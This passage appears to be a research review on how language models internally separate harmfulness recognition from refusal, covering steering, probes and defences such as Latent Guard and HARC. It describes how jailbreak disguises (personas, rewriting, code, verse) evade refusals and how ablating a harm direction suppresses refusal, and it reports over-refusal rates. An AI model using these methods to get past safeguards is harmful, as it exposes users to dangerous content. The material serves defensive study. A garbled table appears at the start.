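| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model refused at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, but the last instruction token was the only one where the activations grouped by harmfulness in every model.

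The harmless requests that the models refused are some evidence against the surface view. Alarming words often cause such refusals, so if the signal followed those words, these requests should have been closer to the harmful cluster.

Zhao and colleagues point out another explanation for the grouping at the last prompt token. The model may have misjudged the harmfulness of the requests it handled wrongly, in which case that token could still represent harmfulness. The clusters alone cannot show which explanation is right, so the researchers tested the effect of changing the activations.

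### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction, which separates refused from answered requests, from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. This is weak evidence of two concepts, because Llorente-Saguer found that changing the extraction method alone can produce a low cosine. Adding either direction also made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two directions.

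The reply inversion test follows each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, which reverses the usual pattern of agreeing to harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. A direction that represents harmfulness should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that triggers words of refusal should push it towards "No".

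| Request | Change to the activations | Answer before | Typical answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmful | Reverse the harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Add the refusal direction | Certainly | No |

Zhao and colleagues reverse the test's labels on their project page and in a forum post, where they write that harmful requests should produce refusal words and harmless ones affirmative words. The labels in their figure captions and slides match the table.

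In the last row, which is the most informative, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed the answer to "No". If that direction represented harmfulness, it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal after an ordinary request but to "Certainly" in this test, so it is not simply tied to one kind of word.

The test provides less evidence about what each direction represents. A model that answers "No" hasn't refused to answer, so the refusal direction may promote negative words more than a decision to decline. The harmfulness direction might represent how dangerous a request sounds rather than how harmful it is, since that could also lead the model to answer "Certainly". Matched benign prompts would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

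Other researchers have found a similar separation. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that models represent the decision to answer and the judgement that a request is safe along nearly orthogonal directions. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose one axis for recognising harm and another for acting on it.

### Harmfulness varies by category

The harmfulness signal may consist of several directions. In the forum post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers report that harmfulness directions can differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) also treats harmfulness as a subspace of many directions, with one dominant. Steering along the dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful behaviour with little loss of usefulness.

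Comparisons between styles need the same mix of risk categories in each style. If the prose prompts were mostly about fraud and the poems mostly about weapons, the poems might score lower on a direction learnt from the prose because of their topic.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They tested it on harmful requests that had gotten past Qwen2 through persuasion. Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also remained largely intact after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions.

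Persuasive wording is fairly close to a change of style, so the 75% is evidence that recognition often persists after such a change, even when the model does not refuse. In the other quarter of cases, the activation was closer to the harmless cluster. The result also does not show how many harmless requests Latent Guard would flag if they used the same persuasive wording, so the wording itself may have moved the activations towards the harmful cluster.

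### A plane with two scores

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, each prompt can be plotted on a plane, with its harmfulness score on one axis and its refusal score on the other. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such a plane to compare three broad kinds of disguise: giving the model a persona, rewriting the request, and hiding it in computer code. The table shows measurements from layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B for disguised prompts that got past the model and for plain harmful and harmless prompts.

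| Prompts | Harmfulness score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low |
| Rewritten | Negative | High |
| Hidden in code | Low | Low |
| Harmless | Low | Low |

The persona prompts fit the view that a model can recognise harm without refusing. The rewritten prompts show the opposite pattern, although rewriting is the disguise most like a change of style. They also got past the model despite a high refusal score, which means the score alone does not determine the reply. This result conflicts with the paper's general claim that successful disguises suppress the refusal direction.

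Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten prompts scored low on harmfulness because they resemble educational or safety-minded text. The scores may also be low because rewriting changed what some requests asked for or removed wording typical of the training prompts. The directions came from AdvBench and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. As with AdvBench and Alpaca, a direction learnt from such different collections can partly measure phrasing.

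The pattern was also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B. Persona and rewritten prompts had moderate to high scores on both axes, and only the prompts hidden in code overlapped with harmless ones. The evidence that rewriting lowers recognition but not refusal therefore comes mainly from one model.

Chua and colleagues then looked at the replies. Once the models began to answer persona or rewritten prompts, their activations resembled those for other harmful replies. The signal was weaker in replies to prompts hidden in code. The researchers measured each group at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find. The result suggests that a model can recognise harmful content while writing it, but not that it recognised the disguised request beforehand.

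### Training the two signals together

HARC is also a training method, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. It measures the cosine similarity of a prompt's activations with the harmfulness direction (p₁) and with the refusal direction (p₂), each at its own token. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p₁) + max(0, 0.5 − p₂)

Suppose a persona prompt has p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies if either similarity is above zero. HARC applies the same penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model on written refusals and keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to its original answers.

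Chua and colleagues tested four kinds of disguise, with 100 harmful requests for each. GPT-4o scored how fully each reply complied, and the researchers converted the average scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They measured needless refusals with XSTest and CoCoNot. The capability score averages five benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each cell gives the result before and after HARC.

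| Model | Compliance with disguised requests | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 0.714 → 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

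Compliance fell sharply in all four models with little loss of capability. The two smaller models also refused fewer harmless XSTest requests. Chua and colleagues say needless refusals in the larger models stayed close to the original level, but such refusals rose more than fivefold in Qwen2.5-72B on CoCoNot.

Ordinary training on refusals explains part of the improvement, but the penalties on the two signals also made a substantial difference. Average compliance across three of the disguises was 0.233 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.400 in Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal training and the protection for harmless answers alone. Adding the penalties to complete the method lowered these figures to 0.120 and 0.173.

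This does not prove that a broken link between recognition and refusal caused the original failures, because the penalties raise both signals on harmful prompts and so can improve recognition as well as refusal. In Llama, the rewritten prompts moved into the region of plain harmful prompts after training, which means their harmfulness scores rose.

HARC helped least with requests hidden in code, where compliance fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5-7B. Chua and colleagues explain that the method amplifies signals already present, and these prompts barely activated either signal. If a style removed the harmfulness signal in the same way, HARC would probably help little unless the training included that style.

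### Evidence that disguises also weaken recognition

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, provide broader evidence that disguises affect recognition. They collected 26 kinds of disguise and 352 harmful prompts, and analysed the effective ones in detail in four chat models that were fairly easy to mislead. To compute a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with the same structure and most of the same words. This direction should depend less on phrasing than one learnt from unrelated prompts.

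Effective disguises lowered the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction in most models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. However, the disguises that lowered the score most were not always the most effective, and one that worked very often in Qwen1.5-14B lowered it relatively little. A weaker harmfulness signal therefore cannot fully explain why the disguises work.

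Ball and colleagues also tested whether the weaker signal contributed to the failures. For each disguise, they computed the average vector from the plain version of a request to the disguised one, over many requests. They then subtracted this vector while models processed prompts that had previously jailbroken them. In Vicuna 13B, 2% of these prompts still succeeded, compared with 66% when they subtracted a random vector instead.

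With the harmfulness component removed from the vectors, 48% of the prompts still succeeded in Vicuna 13B. Removing the component also weakened the vectors' effect considerably in five other models, including three Llama models, but hardly at all in MPT 7B. Much of the benefit in most models therefore came from restoring the harmfulness signal. Even without that component, the vectors worked better than random ones, so the disguises must also have changed something else.

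These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim by Zhao and colleagues. The conference abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* states that certain disguises reduce refusal "without suppressing" the model's belief that a request is harmful. The earlier abstract uses "without reversing", which is easier to defend. For example, if scores above 2 count as harmful, a disguise that lowers a request's score from 4 to 2.5 weakens the signal without reversing the classification. The weaker signal could still make refusal less likely.

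The two studies may also have measured partly different things. Ball and colleagues note that activations around the end of the instruction can reflect the decision to refuse, so some of the fall in their harmfulness score may be a fall in refusal. They repeated the analysis with a direction computed from activations averaged over all tokens. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but the conclusions were similar.

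Neither study shows what happens when a harmful request is written in verse. Ball and colleagues' "poems" category lowered the harmfulness score more than most, but it leaves the request itself in prose. They also tested translation into Italian, which rarely got the models to comply. The activation shifts from effective disguises resembled one another much more than they resembled the shift from translation. Translation and disguise can therefore affect a model differently, even though both change a request's surface form.

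### What the view predicts for style

If recognition and refusal are separate and style affects only refusal, rewriting a harmful request as a poem should leave its harmfulness score steady and lower its refusal score. Because verse might shift every score, the prediction concerns the gap between harmful and harmless requests:

harmfulness gap in verse ≈ harmfulness gap in prose

refusal gap in verse < refusal gap in prose

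The second line is a weak test. Activations at the last prompt token tend to follow the model's behaviour, so the refusal score will usually be low for poems that the model answers. The prediction could fail on the first line. The harmfulness score should also stay above a threshold chosen on prose.

The prediction would be wrong if the harmfulness gap shrank substantially in poems that human judges agreed still made the same request. It would also be wrong if the model refused poems and prose requests equally often whenever their harmfulness scores matched, because style would then have no effect on refusal beyond its effect on those scores.

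Activation patching could distinguish these possibilities more directly. If the model refused a poem after its harmfulness score was changed to match the prose version's, weak recognition would explain the original failure. If the model still answered, but refused after a similar change to the refusal score, the problem would be in the link between recognition and refusal.

Fixing the layer and token positions in advance is especially important when testing this view. Otherwise, a researcher who found no harmfulness signal at the end of a poem could search elsewhere, even in the model's own reply, until one appeared. Almost no result could then count as evidence against the view.

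## The layers at which harmfulness separates from wording

To choose a layer in advance, a researcher needs some idea of where a signal of harm that does not depend on wording would appear. Wording should matter least in the middle layers if models detect harm through shared meaning, but it should matter at every layer if probes mostly pick up surface cues. If recognition of harm and refusal are separate, their signals may peak at different layers.

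Discussions of depth often run three claims together:

- Harm becomes more readable with depth, so a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts better at later layers.
- Harm becomes less dependent on form with depth, so rewriting a request changes its score less, relative to the gap between harmful and harmless requests.
- The model uses the signal at a given depth, so changing it there changes whether the model refuses.

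Suppose that at layer 5 harmful prompts score 2 points higher than harmless ones on average, and verse lowers every score by 1. At layer 20 the gap is 6 and verse lowers every score by 3. If the standard deviation within each group stays at 1, harm is easier to detect at layer 20, where the AUROC within each style is almost 1, up from 0.92 at layer 5. But verse still shifts the score by half the gap, so the signal depends on form as much as before. Neither the AUROC nor the ratio of the shift to the gap shows which layer refusal depends on.

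### Surface cues early, finer distinctions later

Balani and Panda trained an English probe at every layer and picked the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out English prompts. With unrelated benign prompts, this was layer 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (46% of the way through) and layer 3 of 32 in Aya-Expanse-8B (9%). With matched benign prompts, it was layer 23 in Qwen (82%) and layer 20 in Aya (63%).

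The two tests probably need different amounts of processing. Single words and short phrases are enough to distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca, and attention can copy that information to the final token within a few layers. To distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person, the model has to combine the verb with its object and work out what the phrase means. Balani and Panda interpret the later peak similarly.

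The exact peaks are uncertain. With unrelated prompts, the English AUROC was 1.000 in both models, so many layers may have tied for the highest score. With matched prompts, it was 0.997 in Qwen. The 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts make 50,000 pairs, so about 150 pairs were ranked in the wrong order. One or two badly misranked prompts could account for all of these errors and could also determine which layer scores highest. The later peak in both models is suggestive, but the AUROC at every layer would be much better evidence.

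The choice of layer also affects how to interpret the poor transfer to low-resource languages with matched prompts. In the same Qwen model, Yang and colleagues found that meaning outweighed language most at layer 19. Balani and Panda read the matched prompts at layer 23, where the languages may already have begun to separate again. Low-resource languages might separate sooner than French and Spanish. Testing transfer at every layer would show how much of the loss comes from the choice of layer.

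### Scores that rise through the network

Mohammad and Bayazıt tracked the harmfulness score across the layers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted a separate direction at each layer and scored 500 randomly chosen harmful and benign prompts. The average harmful score rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average benign score stayed close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the rise starts a quarter of the way through the model and continues to the last layer.

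Such a rise could simply reflect larger activations. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so vectors can grow longer with depth, and a longer vector has a larger projection even if it points the same way. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) scores 2.0 and (4, 2) scores 4.0. Mohammad and Bayazıt controlled for this by dividing each projection by the length of the activation:

p = (h · v) / ‖h‖

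Both activations in the example then score 0.89, so the reported rise comes from a change in the activations' direction, not their size. Without the correction, the detector's F1 fell by about two points.

How easily harmfulness can be read from a layer depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average, so a rising average can be misleading. Suppose benign prompts score near zero at both an early and a late layer. Harmful prompts would be easier to separate from them at the early layer if they averaged 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02 there, and 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the late one. Mohammad and Bayazıt's tests of their detector on parts of the network are more informative than the averages.

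| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| All layers, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

F1 improved by about four points between the early and middle thirds of the layers and then barely changed, although the average score kept rising. Random directions also did surprisingly well, so a detector can evidently get much of its accuracy from differences between the prompts that show up in almost any direction.

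The detector, HERALD, classifies a prompt from the shape of its scores across layers. It uses seven features, including the final score, the total rise, how consistently the score rises and the first layer at which it passes a threshold. A small network of 288 parameters classifies the prompt from these features. In OLMo2-7B, the final score alone gave an F1 of 87.8, and adding the other features raised it by 1.5 points. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, they raised F1 by 2.1 points to 98.4.

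*NeuroBreak* (2025) found a clearer improvement with depth. Its probes were 76% accurate in the shallow layers and up to 93% in later ones, on 400 prompts from a safety benchmark that included disguised attacks.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also compared kinds of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score passed the threshold at layer 7.4 on average for jailbreaks (23% of depth), 14.2 for direct harmful requests (44%) and 19.4 for social stereotypes (61%). They explain that jailbreaks conceal their intent at first and reveal it gradually. But the intent is revealed over the words of the prompt, not over the model's layers. The final token can draw on the whole prompt from the first layer onwards, and a well-hidden intent should take more layers to work out than a plain one.

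The early onset makes more sense if the direction partly responds to the typical format of jailbreaks, which a model could detect from surface cues. Harmless prompts in the same format would test this, but the comparison gives only one average for all benign prompts. HERALD copes fairly well with unfamiliar wording, with an F1 of 95.7 in OLMo2-7B on 412 jailbreaks that shared few phrases with its training data and used other kinds of disguise. That result combines all the layers, so it doesn't show whether later layers depend less on form.

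### Different measurements, different peaks

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, studied how four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters represent social media posts about self-harm. They trained probes at every layer on two collections of posts. The probes worked best at the last layer or the one before it, reported as 93% to 97% of depth. The best AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 on one collection and from 0.92 to 0.97 on the other.

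These posts describe distress and are not requests, so the results may differ for harmful instructions. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros also did not normalise the activations, which could have favoured the late layers. Their method of fitting probes penalises large weights. If activations are twice as long, a probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, and the penalty falls to a quarter. The same penalty setting therefore lets the probe fit the data more closely wherever activations are larger. Balani and Panda avoided this by rescaling every activation value before fitting their probes.

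The peak layer also depended on the method, even with the same activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe's AUROC on the second collection kept rising until layer 27 of 28. But measured in standard deviations along the difference between their averages, the two groups were furthest apart at layer 14.

The direction changed with depth. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of a network averaged 0.14 to 0.38. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that a direction from an early layer does not transfer to late ones. They infer this from the cosine similarities and did not score late activations with early directions. Llorente-Saguer's comparison of extraction methods showed that a low cosine similarity does not rule out transfer.

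The change of direction matters most for studies that apply one direction at every layer, because the signal may seem to vanish when only its direction has changed. Fitting a new direction at each layer avoids this problem, but each layer's score is then a different measurement. The direction at layer 5 might mostly track alarming words and the one at layer 25 mostly intent, and a smooth curve through their scores would hide that change.

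The layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts can also change with how the tokens are combined. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has 24 layers, Llorente-Saguer found that the best layer was 20 when taking the largest values across the prompt and 12 when taking the last token. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, the same change moved the best layer in the opposite direction, from 7 to 11. Both comparisons used the same prompts and template.

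The choice of score can also affect the layers at which harmfulness appears readable. Across three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llorente-Saguer's projection scores had an AUROC below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, while a score based on the angle between the activation and a learned direction stayed above 0.95 throughout. Someone using only the projection scores would conclude that harmfulness was hard to read through most of the network. The difference may be partly because the angle ignores activation size, but the angle score also uses a different direction.

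### A signal that peaks and then falls

In a forum post about Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Hoffend (2025) reports that the signal for jailbreaks peaks before the end of the network and then drops. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant meant to have harmful intent, and a paraphrase of the base. At each of the 80 layers, Hoffend calculated

score = distance from base to variant − distance from base to paraphrase

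where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so activation size has no effect. For ordinary harmful requests, the score peaked at layers 75 to 77 (94% to 96% of depth) and had fallen by 6% to 13% at the end. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 (83%) and then fell by 51%. The jailbreak peak is early only by comparison with the other requests.

Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase makes the experiment nearly a test of form against meaning at each layer. But the score is a difference, which can grow while the relative effect of form stays the same. Suppose that at an early layer the variant is 0.04 from the base and the paraphrase is 0.02 from it, and that at a late layer these distances are 0.60 and 0.30. The score rises from 0.02 to 0.30, but the paraphrase still has half the effect of the variant. The ratio of the two distances would show whether form had become less important.

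Hoffend suggests that the model may recognise jailbreaks but override that recognition in its late layers. He acknowledges other explanations, because the experiment had no harmless prompts with jailbreak-style formatting. How the jailbreak sets were built may be a bigger problem. In the published example, the base and the variant differ only in the text wrapped around the same request. If the other sets were similar, the score mainly measures how much the wrapping changes the activation. A late drop would then mean that the wrapping mattered less, which would support the hypothesis about depth rather than a loss of recognition.

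### Where the signal affects refusal

To find where the signal affects behaviour, Aziz and colleagues removed a harmfulness direction at each layer in turn and measured how often the models refused harmful prompts in high-resource languages. Refusal fell most at layer 15 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, where it dropped almost to zero, and at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, where it dropped below 15%. It stayed much higher when they removed the direction well before or after the middle layers.

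Removing the direction pooled from ten languages reduced refusal more than removing the English direction did in Qwen and Gemma, and by a similar amount in Llama. The part of the signal that languages share may therefore matter most for refusal, but the larger effect could also arise because pooling ten languages gives a less noisy estimate.

Mohammad and Bayazıt ran a smaller test on 200 jailbreaks that the models usually refused. They removed the direction at the layer where the score rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18, and repeated the test at layers 4 and 30.

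| Where they removed the direction | Llama-3.1-8B refusals | OLMo2-7B refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer of fastest rise | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

The models still refused most of the jailbreaks. The effect was smaller than in Aziz and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the direction was fitted with linear discriminant analysis. Removing a direction fitted this way can leave much of the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in place.

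Both experiments show that middle layers matter for refusal, but not that the harm signal is clearest there. Later layers can write the signal again if it is removed early. If it is removed late, the change can affect only the few remaining layers, and the model may already have passed the information on in another form. The effect of removing the signal would therefore tend to peak in the middle layers even if harm were easier to read near the end.

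The results are easier to compare as percentages of each model's depth.

| What peaks | Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, unrelated benign prompts | Aya-Expanse-8B | 3 of 32 | 9% |
| Probe accuracy, unrelated benign prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | 13 of 28 | 46% |
| Probe accuracy, matched benign prompts | Aya-Expanse-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Probe accuracy, matched benign prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | 23 of 28 | 82% |
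| Probe accuracy, self-harm posts | Four small models | Last or next to last | 93–97% |
| Distance score, jailbreaks | Llama-3.1-70B | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| Distance score, ordinary harmful requests | Llama-3.1-70B | 75–77 of 80 | 94–96% |
| Effect of removal on refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 | 31% |
| Effect of removal on refusal | Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 | 48% |
| Effect of removal on refusal | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 of 28 | 54% |
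| Grouping by meaning over language | Llama-3.1-8B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Grouping by meaning over language | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 68% |

Three of the studies used Qwen2.5-7B, so their results are the most comparable. In that model, removing the harm direction has its largest effect 54% of the way through the layers. Representations of different languages are most alike at 68%, and probes best separate matched prompts at 82%. Refusal may therefore depend partly on a coarse signal that forms before the model has fully distinguished a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous, which would help explain why chat models refuse some harmless questions with alarming words. But the order of these peaks comes from separate experiments with different prompts, and at least one peak may be barely higher than the values at other layers.

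### Whether wording matters less with depth

These experiments test whether harmfulness can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses that signal. They don't directly test whether the signal depends less on form at later layers. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this, by varying the language of the prompt. They plotted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for harmful and harmless prompts in English and Swahili in two dimensions. In layers near the input and output, the two languages formed separate clusters, each with a visible boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. In the middle layers, harmful prompts in both languages clustered together, as did harmless ones.

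In these maps, harmful requests can be told apart from harmless ones at all three depths, but the languages share a representation of harm only at the middle depth. A probe trained and tested only on English could do well at every depth without revealing this difference. The maps match the hump-shaped profile for meaning in general, and they are evidence against the idea that form matters steadily less towards the output. However, this evidence is only visual. The maps were made with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances, and the researchers did not measure how far apart the clusters were.

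To make a model safer, Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harm at one layer, using English, Chinese and Korean data, and then trained the model to take the classifier's output into account when replying. Across ten languages, harmful requests succeeded 2.8% of the time on average with the classifier at layer 14, and 8.0% with it at the final layer. Placing it earlier than layer 14 also gave worse results. This supports a harm signal shared across languages in the middle layers, but the success rate also depends on how well the model learnt to use the classifier, and the average includes the training languages.

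The evidence is thinner for wording within one language. The rise that Mohammad and Bayazıt found persists when requests are paraphrased, but the differences between paraphrases could be growing just as fast. A direct test would compare, at each layer, the spread among versions of the same request with the gap between harmful and harmless requests. Their method already scores every prompt at every layer, so the test would need only a suitable set of prompts.

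## Whether the finding extends from languages to poems and stories

Such a set should include poems and stories, because models handle harmful requests much less safely in these genres. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewriting harmful requests as verse led to more unsafe replies across 25 models, and *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) found the same for tales across 26 models. Bisconti and colleagues leave open whether models can learn to recognise harmful intent whatever its surface form. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) offers a large set of test prompts for measuring the gap between a model's robustness to direct requests and to changes of style.

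A model that gives a useful but unsafe answer to a request written as a poem must have identified the request. To that extent, the finding about shared meaning probably extends from languages to verse. But a model could represent the topic and task the same way in verse and prose and still give the poem a lower harmfulness score.

### Attention in verse and prose

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* compares what happens inside Qwen3-14B when it answers harmful prompts written in prose and in verse. The model gave unsafe replies to the prose prompts 10.4% of the time and to the verse prompts 46.9% of the time. The prose prompts came from a publicly available safety benchmark, and another language model wrote the verse versions.

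The researchers then recorded attention weights, which measure how strongly each new token of the reply draws on each token of the prompt. The model has 40 layers, and each layer has 40 attention heads that work in parallel, so a single reply produces a huge number of weights. To compare prompts of different lengths, the researchers kept the strongest weight from any head and averaged these within groups:

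- three stages of the reply's first 50 tokens
- four groups of layers, numbered 0, 1–4, 5–6 and 7–39
- six kinds of prompt token: figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation

This gives 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 features for each prompt. One is the average attention to punctuation in layers 5 and 6 during the first 17 tokens of the reply. The table shows how accurate three kinds of classifier were with these features.

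| What the classifier predicts | Linear probe | Small neural network | Support vector classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Safe or unsafe reply, prose only | 67.3% | 63.8% | 60.1% |
| Safe or unsafe reply, verse only | 65.8% | 67.1% | 65.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time in prose, where the researchers balanced the two classes, and always answering "safe" would be right 53% of the time in verse. The features therefore contain some information about the reply, but far less than about the form of the prompt.

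The probe's high accuracy on form may come from detecting layout and length more than anything specific to poetry. Attention to punctuation was the strongest predictor, and this category includes line breaks, which are much more common in verse. Length could matter too, because the poems were much longer than the prose. Each head's weights add up to 1, so a longer prompt leaves less attention for each token. Comparing the probe with a classifier that used only layout and length would show how much the attention features add.

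The researchers conclude that verse changes how the model processes a prompt in ways largely independent of its detection of harmful content. Their data do not establish this, because all the prompts were harmful and the labels describe the model's replies. The model might have detected harm in every prompt and answered some anyway, or detected it in very few. A probe could predict the replies with 66% accuracy in either case.

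Attention weights also show where a head takes information from, but not what that information is or what the rest of the model does with it. The researchers suggest that the computation relevant to safety involves the MLPs and the residual stream. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) supports this with interventions on individual components. Late MLP layers were the main cause of harmful answers, while most attention layers had almost no effect. The exceptions were the earliest attention layers, which that paper's researchers interpret as establishing that the prompt is harmful in its context.

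If that is right, the 72 features also measure attention too late, because they record it while the model writes its reply, whereas the model would recognise harm mostly while reading the prompt. The features also give little information about depth, because they combine layers 7 to 39 into one group. The study used a single model, so the results may not hold for others.

Attention to the harmful request was the most important predictor of safety in both prose and verse. But attention to scene-setting and to function words predicted safe replies in one form and unsafe replies in the other, so the model may not use the same cues in both. If this difference held up, it would count against the use grade, but the probes were too weak for their individual weights to mean much.

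In a smaller test on 30 pairs of prompts, no single poetic device explained the effect, but the loss of explicit harmful vocabulary mattered. The model's safeguards may depend on particular words, as the surface view predicts. Alternatively, the requests may have become less clearly harmful without those words, in which case the rewriting changed their content as well as their style.

### When rewriting changes the request

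Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured how often rewording changes a request's intent. They sent five chat models 370 harmful requests in the original English and in four rewordings: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They reworded the 250 safe questions in XSTest in the same ways. They did not test requests written in verse.

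The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a safe reply in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one rewording. It also gives the share of harmless questions that the model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one rewording.

| Model | Harmful requests with a new unsafe reply | Harmless questions newly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 6.0% |
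| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 18.0% |

No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and most of those showed fewer unsafe replies after rewording. The totals in the table are larger because different requests drew unsafe replies in different rewordings. GPT-4o, for instance, gave unsafe replies to between 4.3% and 7.0% of requests in each form, but 12.4% of requests drew an unsafe reply in at least one form. Random variation between replies doesn't explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompts to two of the models five times, none of the requests that had received a safe reply received an unsafe one.

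If a style lowered every harmfulness score by the same amount, models would miss more harmful requests but wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones. Here both kinds of error appeared, while the average rates of unsafe replies changed little. That looks more like individual requests crossing the threshold in both directions, which a new threshold could not correct. This evidence is indirect because the table combines four rewordings, so one may have caused most of the unsafe replies and another most of the refusals, and because the harmful and harmless requests covered different topics.

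A language model judged that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions kept the harmful intent, compared with 82% of the indirect questions. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the rewordings that kept the intent, the share of requests with an unsafe reply in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change in GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. Changed intent therefore explains little of that share. However, the same model judged both intent and safety, so its mistakes on the two may be related.

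Changed intent is a bigger problem for refusal rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese translations, but its unsafe replies also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%, so the drop in refusals doesn't by itself show a loss of safety. The model answered more requests without giving harmful help, perhaps because some requests became milder in translation, or because the researchers limited replies to 256 tokens, which cut off later harmful content.

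For poems, the effect of losing the harmful intent in a rewrite depends on the measure. If a fifth of the poems in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* no longer asked for anything harmful, and all of these received safe replies, the unsafe rate among the remaining poems would be 46.9 / 0.8 = 58.6%. Lost intent would therefore hide part of the rise in the unsafe rate from 10.4% to 46.9%, not explain it. A rewrite can also turn a vague prompt into a more definite request, which would raise the unsafe rate for reasons unrelated to style.

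For the harmfulness score, lost intent has the opposite effect and makes any failure to recognise harm in verse look larger than it is. Ruling this out would require people who have not seen the scores or the replies to compare each poem with its original.

### Harm in eight grammatical forms

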